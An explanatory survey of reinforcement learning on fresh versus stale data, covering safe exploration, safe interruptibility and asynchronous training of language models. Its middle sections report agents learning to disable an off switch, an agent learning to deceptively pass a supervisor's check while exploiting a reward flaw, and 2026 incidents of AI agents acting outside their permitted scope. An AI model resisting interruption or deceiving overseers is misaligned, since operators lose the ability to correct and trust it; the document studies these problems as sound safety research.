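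In five simulated tasks, SOOPER started from policies trained under the wrong dynamics and stayed within the limit throughout training. It earned at least as much reward as every other method that stayed within the limit. It also kept to its limits when it started from a policy trained on 2 million recorded transitions, and in a task where the agent's only observations were small greyscale images.

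The most relevant test used a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. The safe policy came from a simulator. Over five training runs on the car, SOOPER roughly doubled the safe policy's reward and satisfied the cost constraint throughout. This is good evidence that the method can work outside a simulator, though the constraint limits only the average cost.

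An error in the forecast can remove the protection. In the example, suppose the forecast for some action is 8, but the true future cost under the safe policy is 15. The agent calculates a total of 8.8 and goes ahead, but the actual total will be about 13, and only handing over earlier would have prevented this. The practical version measures uncertainty by the disagreement between several neural networks, which may all be wrong together, as in other ensembles. Too much disagreement is less dangerous, because it makes the agent hand over too often and learn slowly.

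### Learning from a random but safe policy

SOOPER's newer policy visits states that its safe policy would avoid. Lim and colleagues use a stricter method, in which a single policy collects all the data and stays fixed throughout training. This policy doesn't have to be good at the task, but it must stay in a safe set of states and choose among safe actions randomly enough for the agent to compare them. A designer can build it by adding noise to a controller, or train it to imitate records that contain no unsafe states.

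The agent learns values from these data while penalising departures from the behaviour policy b. Its target is

$$R_{t+1} + \gamma\,\alpha \log \sum_a \tilde{b}(a \mid S_{t+1})\,\exp\!\big(Q(S_{t+1},a)/\alpha\big)$$

This is like the maximum in Q-learning, except that an action counts for less if b rarely takes it. The weight α works like the temperature in soft actor-critic. If b picks all actions equally often, the method reduces to an older entropy-based form of Q-learning. The final policy chooses each action with probability proportional to b̃ · exp(Q/α), where b̃ is b mixed with a small share of uniformly random choice so that no probability is exactly zero.

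The smoothing matters for safety. Take the cell beside the cliff again, with correct estimates of −10 for right and −12 for up and left, and an untried "down" still at 0. Let b go right 60% of the time, and up or left 20% each. The following values come from the formulas above, leaving out the reward and the discount:

| Rule | Value of the cell | Chance that the final policy steps off |
|---|---|---|
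| Q-learning | 0 | 100% |
| α = 1, 1% smoothing | −6.0 | 99% |
| α = 5, 1% smoothing | −10.6 | 2% |
| α = 1, no smoothing | −10.4 | 0 |

With 1% smoothing, b̃ gives "down" a probability of 0.0025, and choosing it every time incurs a penalty of only about 6α. At α = 1 this is less than the error in the estimate, so the untried action still scores highest. Lim and colleagues note that the smoothing doesn't affect safety during training, because the unsmoothed policy collects the data. It can affect the policy the designer deploys afterwards. Removing the smoothing when extracting the final policy would help, as would starting all estimates at the lowest possible return.

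Lim and colleagues prove that the values have a unique solution. They assume rather than prove that training is safe, because they require the behaviour policy to stay inside the safe set. If the designer defines that set wrongly, or noise occasionally takes the controller outside it, the agent will enter unsafe states as often as the behaviour policy does. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that a small probability of entering unsafe states may remain in practice.

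Their first test was FrozenLake, a grid of 16 squares with holes in the ice. The agent learned from a hand-made policy that never chose an action leading to a hole. It outperformed that policy and learned faster and more steadily than standard Q-learning. But the reward in this task is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, so an estimate of 0 for an untried action is already the lowest possible value. The overestimation in the cliff example can't arise unless a designer starts the estimates above zero.

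CartPole is a harder test. The agent balances a pole on a moving cart for up to 500 steps, and Lim and colleagues counted any tilt beyond 9 degrees as unsafe. They compared their method with CQL, BCQ, IQL and other algorithms over five runs, with all of them learning from the same safe policies. With two discrete actions, their agent consistently reached the best possible score, while most of the others failed or were unstable. Among policies that lasted all 500 steps, theirs tilted the pole least. With continuous actions, their agent also learned smoothly, except in two more restricted settings where its estimate of the behaviour policy was poor. In those settings it was overly cautious and scored badly, and some other methods did better because they could extrapolate beyond the data.

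The method therefore restricts new actions throughout training. If the safe controller always approaches a shelf from the left, the agent will never learn whether approaching from the right is better. A designer can widen the behaviour policy, but then someone has to establish that the added actions are safe. The methods of Moldovan and Abbeel and of Wendl and colleagues address this problem.

### Exploration in isolated environments

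Designers can also let the agent enter unsafe states where they do no harm, such as in a simulator. This is safe only if nothing the agent does in training affects the outside world. A simulated cliff easily meets this condition, but an agent that uses software tools may issue the same commands in training as on a real system, and then only the isolation around the environment stops them from having real effects. If the isolation fails, the agent explores the real system at a rate the designer chose assuming accidents were harmless. Even if isolation fails in only one episode in a million, a run of ten million episodes will have about ten failures. A second barrier helps greatly if it fails independently of the first, but one configuration mistake may disable both. If actions outside the isolated environment raise the reward, training will make them more frequent.

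In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some reinforcement learning after AI agents acted outside their permitted scope. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports a pause of several weeks for its higher-risk training environments. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August, though some environments still awaited manual review. The incidents Anthropic described happened in evaluations, which depend on isolation as training does. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any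 frontier reinforcement learning run. A later OpenAI pause ended on 1 October, as UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access* reports. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) advises against relying on isolation alone for highly capable models, and recommends training them without live internet access and monitoring what they do.

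## What happens when something else changes the agent's actions?

An agent may execute an action its policy didn't choose for reasons other than exploration. An operator may press a stop button, a recovery controller may take over, or damage may make a motor respond erratically. As with exploration, the agent can include the effects of these changes in its estimates or leave them out. Leaving them out can keep the agent from learning to avoid its operator, but it can also keep the agent from learning to avoid damage.

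### Interruptions as forced exploration

In 2016, Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, modelled an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's policy:

$$\pi_{\text{int}}(a \mid s) = \theta I(s)\,\pi_{\text{stop}}(a \mid s) + (1-\theta I(s))\,\pi(a \mid s)$$

Here π_stop is the policy the operator imposes, such as backing away from an edge. I(s), between 0 and 1, determines where interruptions apply, and θ limits how reliably the agent obeys them. The formula has the same form as ε-greedy choice, with the operator's policy in place of uniformly random actions.

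A policy is safely interruptible if interruptions during learning don't permanently change what the agent learns to do when nobody interrupts it. More exactly, for every I and every imposed policy, there must be a sequence of values of θ, rising to 1, under which the agent's own policy becomes as good as the best uninterrupted policy. Orseau and Armstrong compare the two policies from the situations that the interrupted agent reaches.

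They assume that the designer has specified the reward correctly, so an interruption contains no information about the task. If the operator intervenes because the reward is wrong, an agent with this property will resume the same behaviour as soon as the operator stops intervening.

### A robot that an operator redirects

Suppose the warehouse robot can also reach the workbench through a packing area. A doorway lies six steps along this route, and the bench is six steps beyond it. At the doorway, the robot can instead turn into a side passage, which takes 30 more steps. On half the trips, people are working beyond the doorway, so an operator makes the robot take the side passage. The figures below leave out the robot's own exploration.

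| | Q-learning | Sarsa |
|---|---|---|
| Going straight on from the doorway | −6 | −6 |
| Taking the side passage | −30 | −30 |
| Value of reaching the doorway | −6 | −18 |
| Estimate for the packing-area route | −12 | −24 |
| Estimate for the corridor | −20 | −20 |
| Route chosen | packing area | corridor |

As with falls from the cliff, Sarsa's estimate includes the forced detours and Q-learning's doesn't. Sarsa avoids the doorway whenever the operator intervenes on more than a third of trips.

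Sarsa's estimates are correct while the interruptions continue. The Q-learning robot averages −24 per trip, four points worse than the corridor. But if a lever near the packing area disabled the operator's control, and using it took five extra steps, the return would be −17, making the lever the best option for Sarsa. Q-learning already values the route at −12 without the lever, so it would not learn to take the extra steps.

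### Exploration conditions and Safe Sarsa

Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and its own exploration falls to zero. They also assumed a table of estimates, bounded rewards, suitable step sizes and an environment in which the agent can get from any state to any other.

Interruptions can prevent the necessary exploration. If the operator redirected the robot at the doorway every time, the robot would never find out what going straight on is worth. One schedule that satisfies the proof is

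$$\varepsilon = \frac{c}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \theta = 1 - \frac{c'}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where n counts visits to the state. With c′ = 1, an agent that should always stop in a given state would disobey on 10% of occasions around the 100th visit and on 1% around the 10,000th. This is unacceptable for an emergency stop. A designer would have to make the agent obey every time and accept that some estimates may never become accurate.

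Ordinary Sarsa fails even with enough exploration. Orseau and Armstrong's counterexample has two states and γ = 0.5. Without interruptions, the best policy earns 1 per step, for a return of 2. If interruptions occur at least half the time in the second state, that policy's return falls below 1.75. An agent that never enters the second state can earn 0.9 per step, for a return of 1.8, so Sarsa learns to avoid that state.

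The proposed remedy, Safe Sarsa, changes one term in the target, replacing the action that the operator imposed with a fresh draw from the agent's own policy. In the warehouse, that draw is normally "straight on", so the estimate for the packing-area route approaches −12. The target still reflects the agent's own exploration, so at a fixed ε of 0.1 the agent should still take the detour around the cliff.

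Orseau and Armstrong also extended their result to an idealised agent that learns to act well, on average over time, in every deterministic computable environment. This agent was a counterexample to the claim that a sufficiently intelligent agent must resist being shut down, but no computer could run it.

### The 2017 gridworld experiments

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, tested safety problems on small grids using Rainbow, an off-policy agent that adds several improvements to DQN, and A2C, an on-policy policy-gradient method. Each agent trained for a million steps with 20 random seeds. They discarded the worst quarter of the runs because A2C was often unstable, so the averages may overstate the performance a designer should expect.

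In the off-switch task, the agent crosses a warehouse to a goal worth 50 points and loses a point per step. On the way it enters a cell where, half the time, an interruption holds it until the episode ends after 100 steps. The agent can disable the interruption by stepping on a button first, but this makes its route longer.

A2C learned to press the button and Rainbow didn't, as the theory predicted, but Rainbow's result depended on which action it recorded. During an interruption, the agent might choose "left" while the override made it execute "up". Leike and colleagues had to change their code so that Rainbow learned from "up". If it had recorded "left", it would have learned that moving left in that cell gets it nowhere, and pressing the button would have looked worthwhile. Storing the chosen action helped Shani and colleagues' agents allow for their own exploration, but here it would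 undo safe interruptibility.

In the whisky-and-gold task, the agent earns 50 for reaching the gold and can earn 5 more by drinking whisky on the way, but the whisky raises its exploration rate to 0.9. With four actions, it then moves in its intended direction 32.5% of the time and in each other direction 22.5% of the time. In open space, it therefore needs about ten steps to make one square of net progress.

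Q-learning's target assumes one step per square even after the drink, because it is the value of the route the agent would follow if it could. Rainbow drank the whisky and earned less with the Q-learning update, but learned to walk around it with a Sarsa update. Leike and colleagues left A2C out of this test because it doesn't explore ε-greedily.

The safe-exploration task in "AI Safety Gridworlds" puts a robot on an island, where entering the water destroys it and ends the episode. The agent receives its distance from the water at every step and should never let this reach zero, even while learning. The on-policy and off-policy agents both learned to reach the goal, but each entered the water more than 100 times. Choosing between them didn't solve the problem because neither could use the distance as a constraint. One suggested remedy is a learned fail-safe policy that overrides dangerous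 actions, but the agent may then learn to avoid the overrides.

In another task, the agent had to pick one of two boxes while an opponent predicted its choice and put the reward in the other. Rainbow learned to use its own random moves, which was less expected because its update leaves exploration out. It kept walking into a wall until a random action sent it to one of the boxes, and it did poorly once ε had fallen to 0.01. The proofs for Q-learning assume that rewards depend only on the state and the action. Here the rewards also depended on how predictable the agent was, which is probably why the theory didn't apply.

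### Modified actions in general

Leike and colleagues attributed the off-switch and whisky results to the difference between on-policy and off-policy learning. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that whether an algorithm is on-policy or off-policy doesn't predict the outcome. Their modified-action Markov decision process adds a function, P_A(a | π, s), that gives the probability of executing action a in state s when the agent's policy is π. This function can represent changes made by operators, faulty motors or exploration noise.

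They reran both tasks with four algorithms, using a smaller whisky grid where the drunken moves tended to lead away from the goal. Their Virtual Sarsa uses the same idea as Safe Sarsa. The evolution strategy tries whole policies and favours those with the highest return.

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning (off-policy) | no | yes |
| Virtual Sarsa (on-policy) | no | yes |
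| Ordinary Sarsa (on-policy) | yes | no |
| Evolution strategy (on-policy) | yes | no |

Every algorithm that left the switch alone also drank the whisky. Indifference to how its actions are really chosen keeps an agent from resisting an operator and also keeps it from noticing damage to itself. Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and has this indifference, so what matters is whether the target uses executed actions or the agent's intended ones. (Its training runs on the off-switch task sometimes switched between strategies, probably because of a fixed step size.)

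A designer can get the right behaviour in both cases by recording the action differently in each. If a worn motor sometimes turns the warehouse robot left when its software commands "straight on", the robot should record "straight on", so that Q-learning treats the fault as part of the environment. If an operator turns the robot left, it should record "left". This method requires knowing whether the motor or the operator caused the turn, and it fails if the change depends on what the agent would do in states other than its current one.

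Langlois and Everitt tested such a case. The agent chose between a simulated and a real task, and could complete either one honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Completing the task honestly earned 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earned 1 and 3. Before allowing a real action, a supervisor checked what the policy would do in simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the real task, and the agent received a reward of −3. The environment also swapped the agent's choice of task 10% of the time.

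The averages here follow from those rules:

- Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa chose the real task and exploited the flaw in both places. The supervisor kept stopping them, and they averaged −2.6.
- Ordinary Sarsa retreated to the simulation, where nobody intervened, and exploited the flaw there for an average of 0.6.
- The evolution strategy behaved honestly in simulation and exploited the flaw in reality, averaging 2.7. An honest policy would have averaged 1.8.

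The evolution strategy earned the most reward by deceptively passing the supervisor's check. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low rewards, because their failures make the flaw obvious to the supervisor. Ordinary Sarsa accounts for interventions at later steps but not for how its policy affects intervention at the current step, so it learned to avoid the supervisor but not to deceive it.

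### Longer returns, neural networks and memory

The guarantee for Q-learning covers one-step updates. Leike and colleagues restricted Rainbow to one-step returns because it quickly learned to avoid the whisky with three-step returns. As in the cliff example, uncorrected longer returns include some of the agent's random moves. In open space after the drink, the first of the three actions gains one square and the next two gain about 0.2 in total, so the estimate is roughly 2.5 steps per square. This is closer to the true figure of ten than Q-learning's estimate of one. But longer returns would also include an operator's interruptions, so an agent that uses them can lose its indifference to interruption even though its designer calls it off-policy.

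Neural networks also weaken the guarantee because their estimates share parameters, so extra visits to the places where an operator sends the agent can change its estimates for other places. Rainbow's success on the off-switch task shows that an agent with a neural network can still be indifferent, but that task uses only a tiny grid.

A network with memory can also behave badly after the operator hands back control. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) simulated an uncrewed aircraft that had to reach its destination through moving traffic with incomplete information. Its policy used a recurrent network, which summarises past observations in an internal state. During an override, the network kept updating that state from manoeuvres the policy hadn't chosen.

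The overrides made information about the task harder to recover from the network's state and raised the risk of collision after the agent regained control. The best of three redesigned networks, which took account of the interruption, reduced these collisions by 74% without making uninterrupted flights worse. The proofs for tabular methods don't cover this risk because they assume that the agent can see the whole current state.

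### Policy gradients

Policy-gradient methods raise the probability of actions that led to high returns. If a controller chose some of those actions, the agent can adjust its policy based on decisions it never made. Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, on a choice between rewards of 1, 0 and −1. The environment modified the agent's choices to favour whichever actions its policy made least likely. Q-learning ignored the modification, always chose the action worth 1 and averaged −0.46, while an evolution strategy adapted and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE did worse than both, averaging −0.54, and Langlois and Everitt left a full explanation to later work.

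Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, give a correction for robots with a recovery controller that takes over outside a designated safe region. Importance ratios don't work if the controller is deterministic, because it has no probability density to divide by. Their method instead leaves the controller's actions out of the gradient:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,G \sum_{t} m_t\, \nabla \log \pi(A_t \mid S_t)\Big]$$

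G is the return of the whole episode, and m_t is 1 when the agent acts and 0 when the controller does. The controller's choices in a given state don't depend on the agent's parameters, so they contribute nothing to the derivative. The gradient estimate is therefore correct on average for the return with takeovers included.

However, takeovers still affect what the method learns, because G includes what happens during them. In the doorway example, it would compare −24 with −20 and take the corridor. This suits a robot whose recovery controller stays on after training, as Daneshmand and colleagues intend, but it doesn't make the robot safely interruptible. Orseau and Armstrong had left open whether methods that search directly for a policy can easily be made safely interruptible.

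In simulation, *SafeExplorer* had 21 to 255 times fewer falls during training than standard PPO on three robots, with equal or better final reward. Much of this reduction presumably comes from the recovery controller, which the designer must already have. The corrected gradient matters more for learning. On a four-legged robot whose recoveries failed 8.7% of the time, the method reached its target score with all ten seeds, while five other methods failed to reach it with any seed.

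### Several agents

An agent can also learn from interruptions to another agent. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. The front car's passenger sometimes brakes, which slows both cars, but is afraid to brake when the second car is close behind. The second car therefore learns to follow too closely, which deters the passenger from braking even though the front car would still obey.

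Requiring convergence to an optimal policy is often too strict with several learners, so "Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning" uses a different definition of safe interruptibility. The agents must keep exploring every state and action, and the distribution of each update, given the current estimates, state and action, must not depend on the interruptions. Q-learning meets the second condition if every agent records the actions of all the others, but not if each agent records only its own.

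In their counterexample, two agents earn 1 if they pick the same number, 0 or 1. Suppose the second agent currently prefers 1 and explores with ε = 0.1, while an operator tries to make it pick 1 every time. When the first agent picks 0, it earns the reward 5% of the time if the second agent ignores the operator, but only 0.5% of the time if the second agent obeys on 90% of steps. The first agent can't see why the reward has become rarer, so it lowers its estimate for 0.

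El Mhamdi and colleagues repair this by signalling to every agent when an interruption occurs and discarding the interrupted steps. This works in their model because whether an interruption occurs doesn't depend on the result of the step. If a warehouse operator intervened only after the robot had slipped, discarding the interrupted steps would remove the slips from the data and make the floor look dry. El Mhamdi and colleagues leave neural networks to later work, and suggest replaying more of the experience from long after an interruption.

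### Shutdown as part of the environment

All these guarantees require the operator to intervene by replacing the agent's action. If the operator shuts the doorway instead, the action of going straight on itself fails half the time. Q-learning will then lower its estimate for the packing-area route to about −24 and avoid it, just as Sarsa does. The same can happen if somebody cuts the robot's power or carries it away.

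Yudkowsky's *Interruptibility* treats the problem as part of corrigibility, the broader aim of building agents that let people correct them. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) considers agents that maximise the discounted sum of a single reward. It proves that no such reward can meet five standard criteria for corrigibility in every environment of a class that includes a shutdown action. The paper proposes separate rewards in a strict order of priority, with safety ahead of the task. The proof is compatible with the result for Q-learning, which ignores an operator's overrides because it doesn't maximise the return it will actually receive.

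Current guidance for AI agents calls for more than indifference. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines interruptibility as people's ability to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, without the agent being able to tamper with the controls. It advises developers to build these controls outside the agent's reasoning loop. An indifferent agent has no incentive to disable its off switch or to protect it, so it would press the button in the gridworld if the shortest route crossed it.

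## When should a language model train on its own fresh outputs?

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, each token is an action, and the model's probabilities for the next token are its policy. Developers first train the model to predict existing text, then often use reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning and use of tools. A wrong answer to a maths problem does no harm during training, so the age of the data mainly affects the speed and stability of training and the quality of the final model. If the model can issue commands that work outside the training environment, the age of the data also affects how much harm the model does during training.

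### How the training works

The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a program scores each one, for example 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method, then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. A policy-gradient update makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. If all eight answers receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

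In synchronous training, the model finishes a batch of answers and the trainer updates the weights before the next batch begins. This keeps the data on-policy, but most processors sit idle while the longest answers finish. In asynchronous training, some processors keep generating answers while others train. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 97 seconds per training step with synchronous training and 26 seconds with asynchronous training on the same number of processors.

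The disadvantage is staleness, the number of policy updates between generating an answer and training on it. Suppose the weights change three times while the model writes an answer, and a quarter of the tokens come from each of versions 10, 11, 12 and 13. The finished answer waits in a pool until the trainer reaches version 17. Its tokens were on average 1.5 updates old when the answer was finished, and the wait adds 4, so its average staleness is 5.5. Longer answers become staler while they are being written, and all answers become staler in the pool if the generators produce them faster than the trainer can use them.

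Even moderate staleness can slow learning. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, early progress was slower at higher staleness limits, and slowest at a limit of 8.

### A mismatch without any delay

Training can be slightly off-policy even if the model trains only on its latest answers. Developers usually generate answers with one program and compute gradients with another. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that both programs load the same weights but differ in numerical precision, low-level routines and the order in which they add numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different sum. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compared token probabilities from the two kinds of program for Qwen3-8B and found clear differences. In some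 positions, the two programs ranked different tokens first.

The differences matter because the importance ratio for a whole answer multiplies the ratios of all its tokens. Suppose each token's ratio varies independently by about 1%. With answers of 2,000 tokens, the effective sample size is about 82% of the number of answers. With 12,000 tokens it is about 30%. If the variation is 5% per token, it is below 1% even for the shorter answers. (These figures assume that the logarithms of the ratios are normally distributed.)

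In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on a task with answers of up to 12,288 tokens. They measured an effective sample size of only 55% of the batch, even without any staleness.

Fresher data can't remove the numerical discrepancy between the program that generates answers and the program that trains the model. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates this discrepancy, which stays roughly constant during training, from policy lag, which grows with the updates. Engineers can reduce the discrepancy with a more precise number format, or with routines whose results don't depend on which other answers are in the batch. They can also correct for it with a separate importance ratio between the two programs. But a ratio for each token corrects only for the choice of that token, not for how likely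 the training program would have been to produce the text before it.

### How staleness makes training collapse

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition maths problems, using answers up to 10 updates old. The effective sample size, which shrinks when a few answers carry most of the weight in an update, declined and then collapsed. The policy then moved abruptly away from the one that had generated the answers, and both reward and accuracy fell sharply. A bad update is more likely when a few answers dominate. Such an update also makes the remaining old answers less representative, so the weights can become still more uneven.

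Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) found in *GAC* that training collapsed earlier when the data was older. Their 1.7-billion-parameter model collapsed at around update 220 with a staleness of 8, update 150 with 16 and update 130 with 32. It did not recover in any of these runs, while synchronous training remained stable.

The cosine similarity between successive gradients, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles, stayed near zero in synchronous training. With a staleness of 16, it began to rise around update 80, about 70 updates before the collapse.

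The likely reason is that a correction's effect shows up only in answers generated after it. With a staleness of 16, the next 16 batches all predate the correction, so training may repeat it on each of them. Sixteen equal steps move the weights four times as far when they all point in the same direction as when they are at right angles to one another.

Uneven weights and repeated corrections could both contribute to a collapse. The experiments don't clearly separate them, because the remedies for both also reduce how far the policy moves. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) found that, in models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, staleness and the learning rate (the step size η) together determined whether uncorrected GRPO stayed stable. This suggests that how far the policy has moved matters more than the number of updates. But a lower learning rate sometimes only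 delayed the collapse. When Huang and colleagues cut theirs to a tenth, training was more stable but slower, and the final accuracy was lower.

### Capped weights and smaller steps

Truncation caps a large importance ratio, while masking discards the token or answer it belongs to. Huang and colleagues tested both on school maths problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a staleness of up to 12. They applied each method to the ratio for each token, the ratio for the whole answer and an average over the answer's tokens. Capping the whole-answer ratio at 8 delayed collapse longest but didn't prevent it. Masking whole answers sometimes discarded nearly all of them, leaving almost nothing to learn from.

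A cap limits the largest weight, but the weights can still be very uneven. If eight answers in a batch of 512 have the maximum weight of 8 and the others have weights near zero, the effective sample size is only about eight.

Huang and colleagues' method, variance controlled policy optimisation (VCPO), keeps the cap and also reduces the learning rate when the effective sample size falls:

$$\eta_{\text{eff}} = \eta\,\sqrt{\frac{n_{\text{eff}}/n}{(n_{\text{eff}}/n)_{\text{on-policy}}}}$$

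Here n is the number of answers in the batch. If the effective sample size is all 512 answers in on-policy training but falls to 32 with stale data, VCPO uses a quarter of the usual learning rate. The square root comes from a rule of thumb for choosing learning rates at different batch sizes. VCPO calculates the effective sample size before capping the weights, so the cap can't hide a drop in it.

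VCPO also changes the baseline, the reward level against which it judges each answer. GRPO uses the group average, while VCPO uses

$$b = \frac{\sum_i w_i^2\,\|g_i\|^2 R_i}{\sum_i w_i^2\,\|g_i\|^2}$$

where w_i is the weight of answer i and ‖g_i‖ is the size of the gradient of its log-probability. Suppose one correct answer has a weight of 3, three wrong answers have weights of 0.5, and all four gradients are the same size. With the average reward of 0.25 as the baseline, the correct answer contributes 3 × 0.75 = 2.25 to the update. With VCPO's baseline of about 0.92, it contributes only 0.23. Subtracting a fixed baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged, so this reduces noise without changing what the model learns on average.

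VCPO matched synchronous training on three tasks with a 7-billion-parameter model. It remained stable at a staleness of up to 128, but training got no faster beyond 10, so 128 was a stress test rather than a useful setting.

VCPO reduced GPU hours most on a maths task in which the model could run code. It used 169 GPU hours to reach 27.8% on an exam, while synchronous training used 420 to reach 26.7%. The paper bases its claim of a 2.5-fold speedup on these figures, but VCPO's figure covers 220 updates and the synchronous figure covers 300, so the speedup per update was only about 1.8-fold. On the other two tasks, with equal numbers of updates, VCPO used 31% and 37% fewer GPU hours.

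### Limiting repeated updates

Xu and colleagues' method, gradient alignment control (GAC), adjusts each update according to the similarity between successive gradients. If the absolute value of the similarity is at most 0.05, the trainer updates the weights normally. If it is 0.3 or more, the trainer skips the update. Between those thresholds, the trainer shrinks the part of the gradient that lies along the previous one and leaves the rest unchanged. At a similarity of 0.2, for example, it multiplies that part by 0.05/0.2, or a quarter.

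The lower threshold comes from on-policy training, but it fits some models better than others. In synchronous training, 98% of Qwen3-8B's updates were within it, compared with 83% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. GAC would therefore alter about one in six of the Llama model's updates even when nothing was wrong.

Qwen3-8B averaged 53.7% on seven maths tests when trained with GAC at a staleness of 16, compared with 53.8% for synchronous training and 48.0% for stale training with ordinary GRPO. GAC also came within half a point of synchronous training with the three smaller models. Xu and colleagues tested only maths and left other tasks, including tool use, to later work.

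### Correcting the value of each step

Importance ratios for single tokens correct how much each choice counts, but the estimate of how good the choice was may still be out of date. Suppose a model can check a calculation by writing a short program. The old policy produced a working program 20% of the time, and the current policy does so 70% of the time. In the old answers, deciding to write a program looks like a poor choice because the program usually failed. Reweighting that decision doesn't correct its estimated value. The value of the warehouse robot's first step towards the stairwell likewise depended on the policy that took over afterwards.

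*COPC* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore corrects both the weights and the advantages. Its method, coupled off-policy correction, is a version of PPO with a network that estimates values. The method ignores a token in the policy update if its ratio is outside 0.80 to 1.28. When it estimates the advantage of earlier tokens, it keeps the later tokens but limits their ratios to the same range.

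This correction can be far from complete. If working and failing programs differed by a single token, their ratios would be 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 and 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, and the limits would change these to 1.28 and 0.80. The estimate would then be for a policy that writes a working program about 29% of the time, instead of 70%. If the difference were spread over many tokens, more of the ratios would stay within the limits and the correction would be more complete.

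Hu and colleagues found that the two corrections need to be chosen together. Relaxing the correction of the advantages raised accuracy when the limit on the weights was strict, but lowered it when the limit was loose. This held at all three staleness levels they tested.

A 4-billion-parameter model averaged 50.3% on five maths tests with COPC, compared with 48.1% without the correction of the advantages. In a search task, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 44.6% with the correction and 40.8% without it. Final results on one maths exam were similar at every staleness tested from 8 to 64. Training steps were about 1.7 times as fast as with synchronous PPO, though this figure appears to come from the default limits of 8 and 14 and doesn't measure the time needed to reach a given score.

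### Discarding surplus answers

Li and colleagues reduce staleness by discarding some finished answers. Their method, PACE, bases the share it discards on how many answers are waiting in the pool for training. If the pool holds 150 answers and the target is 100, PACE calculates a share of one third, then smooths this figure over recent updates. If the pool is at or below its target, the share falls towards zero so that the trainer doesn't run out of data.

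Choosing which answers to discard is the difficult part. Harder problems tend to need longer answers, which become staler while the model writes them. Always discarding the stalest answers can therefore leave mostly short answers to easy problems. Li and colleagues found signs of this when they ranked answers by staleness alone. The training reward rose above that of synchronous training, and in a separate check, answers to problems the model solved less often were staler.

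PACE instead measures how much the probabilities of an answer's earlier tokens have changed since the model wrote them. The more they have changed relative to other recent answers, the more the staleness from writing counts:

$$\text{score} = \text{staleness from waiting} + F \times \text{staleness from writing}$$

F lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a long answer became 6 updates stale while the model was writing it and 4 more while the answer waited, but its token probabilities have hardly changed, so F = 0.1. Its score is 4 + 0.1 × 6 = 4.6. A short answer that became 1 update stale during writing and 6 more while waiting, with F = 0.9, scores 6 + 0.9 × 1 = 6.9. PACE would therefore discard the short answer first, although the long one has greater total staleness (10 updates versus 7).

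On six maths tests, Qwen3-8B averaged 41.3% with PACE and 39.2% with ranking by total staleness. This suggests that PACE reduces the bias towards easy problems, but doesn't show that the bias is gone. PACE took 28 seconds per step, only 2 seconds more than ordinary asynchronous training.

### How strong is the evidence?

Each group tested its own method:

| Method | Model and task | Staleness | With the method | Synchronous | Asynchronous without it |
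|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCPO | Qwen2.5-7B, competition maths | up to 10 | 71.6% | 72.0% | became unstable |
| GAC | Qwen3-8B, seven maths tests | 16 | 53.7% | 53.8% | 48.0% |
| COPC | Qwen3-4B, five maths tests with code | up to 8 | 50.3% | – | 43.6% |
| PACE | Qwen3-8B, six maths tests | threshold of 8 | 41.3% | 41.1% | 36.3% |

(VCPO's comparison run capped the weights of whole answers. The PACE threshold limits unfinished and waiting work, so some answers may be staler.)

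The scores in the table come from different tests and training set-ups, so they can't be used to rank the methods. None of the four papers tests its method against one from the other three. Three of them test M2PO, an older method that masks tokens with extreme ratios. M2PO performed better than ordinary asynchronous training in Xu and colleagues' tests and in Li and colleagues', but collapsed in Huang and colleagues', so a method that works in one training system may fail in another. Huang and colleagues suspect it collapsed because their data mixed answers of different ages.

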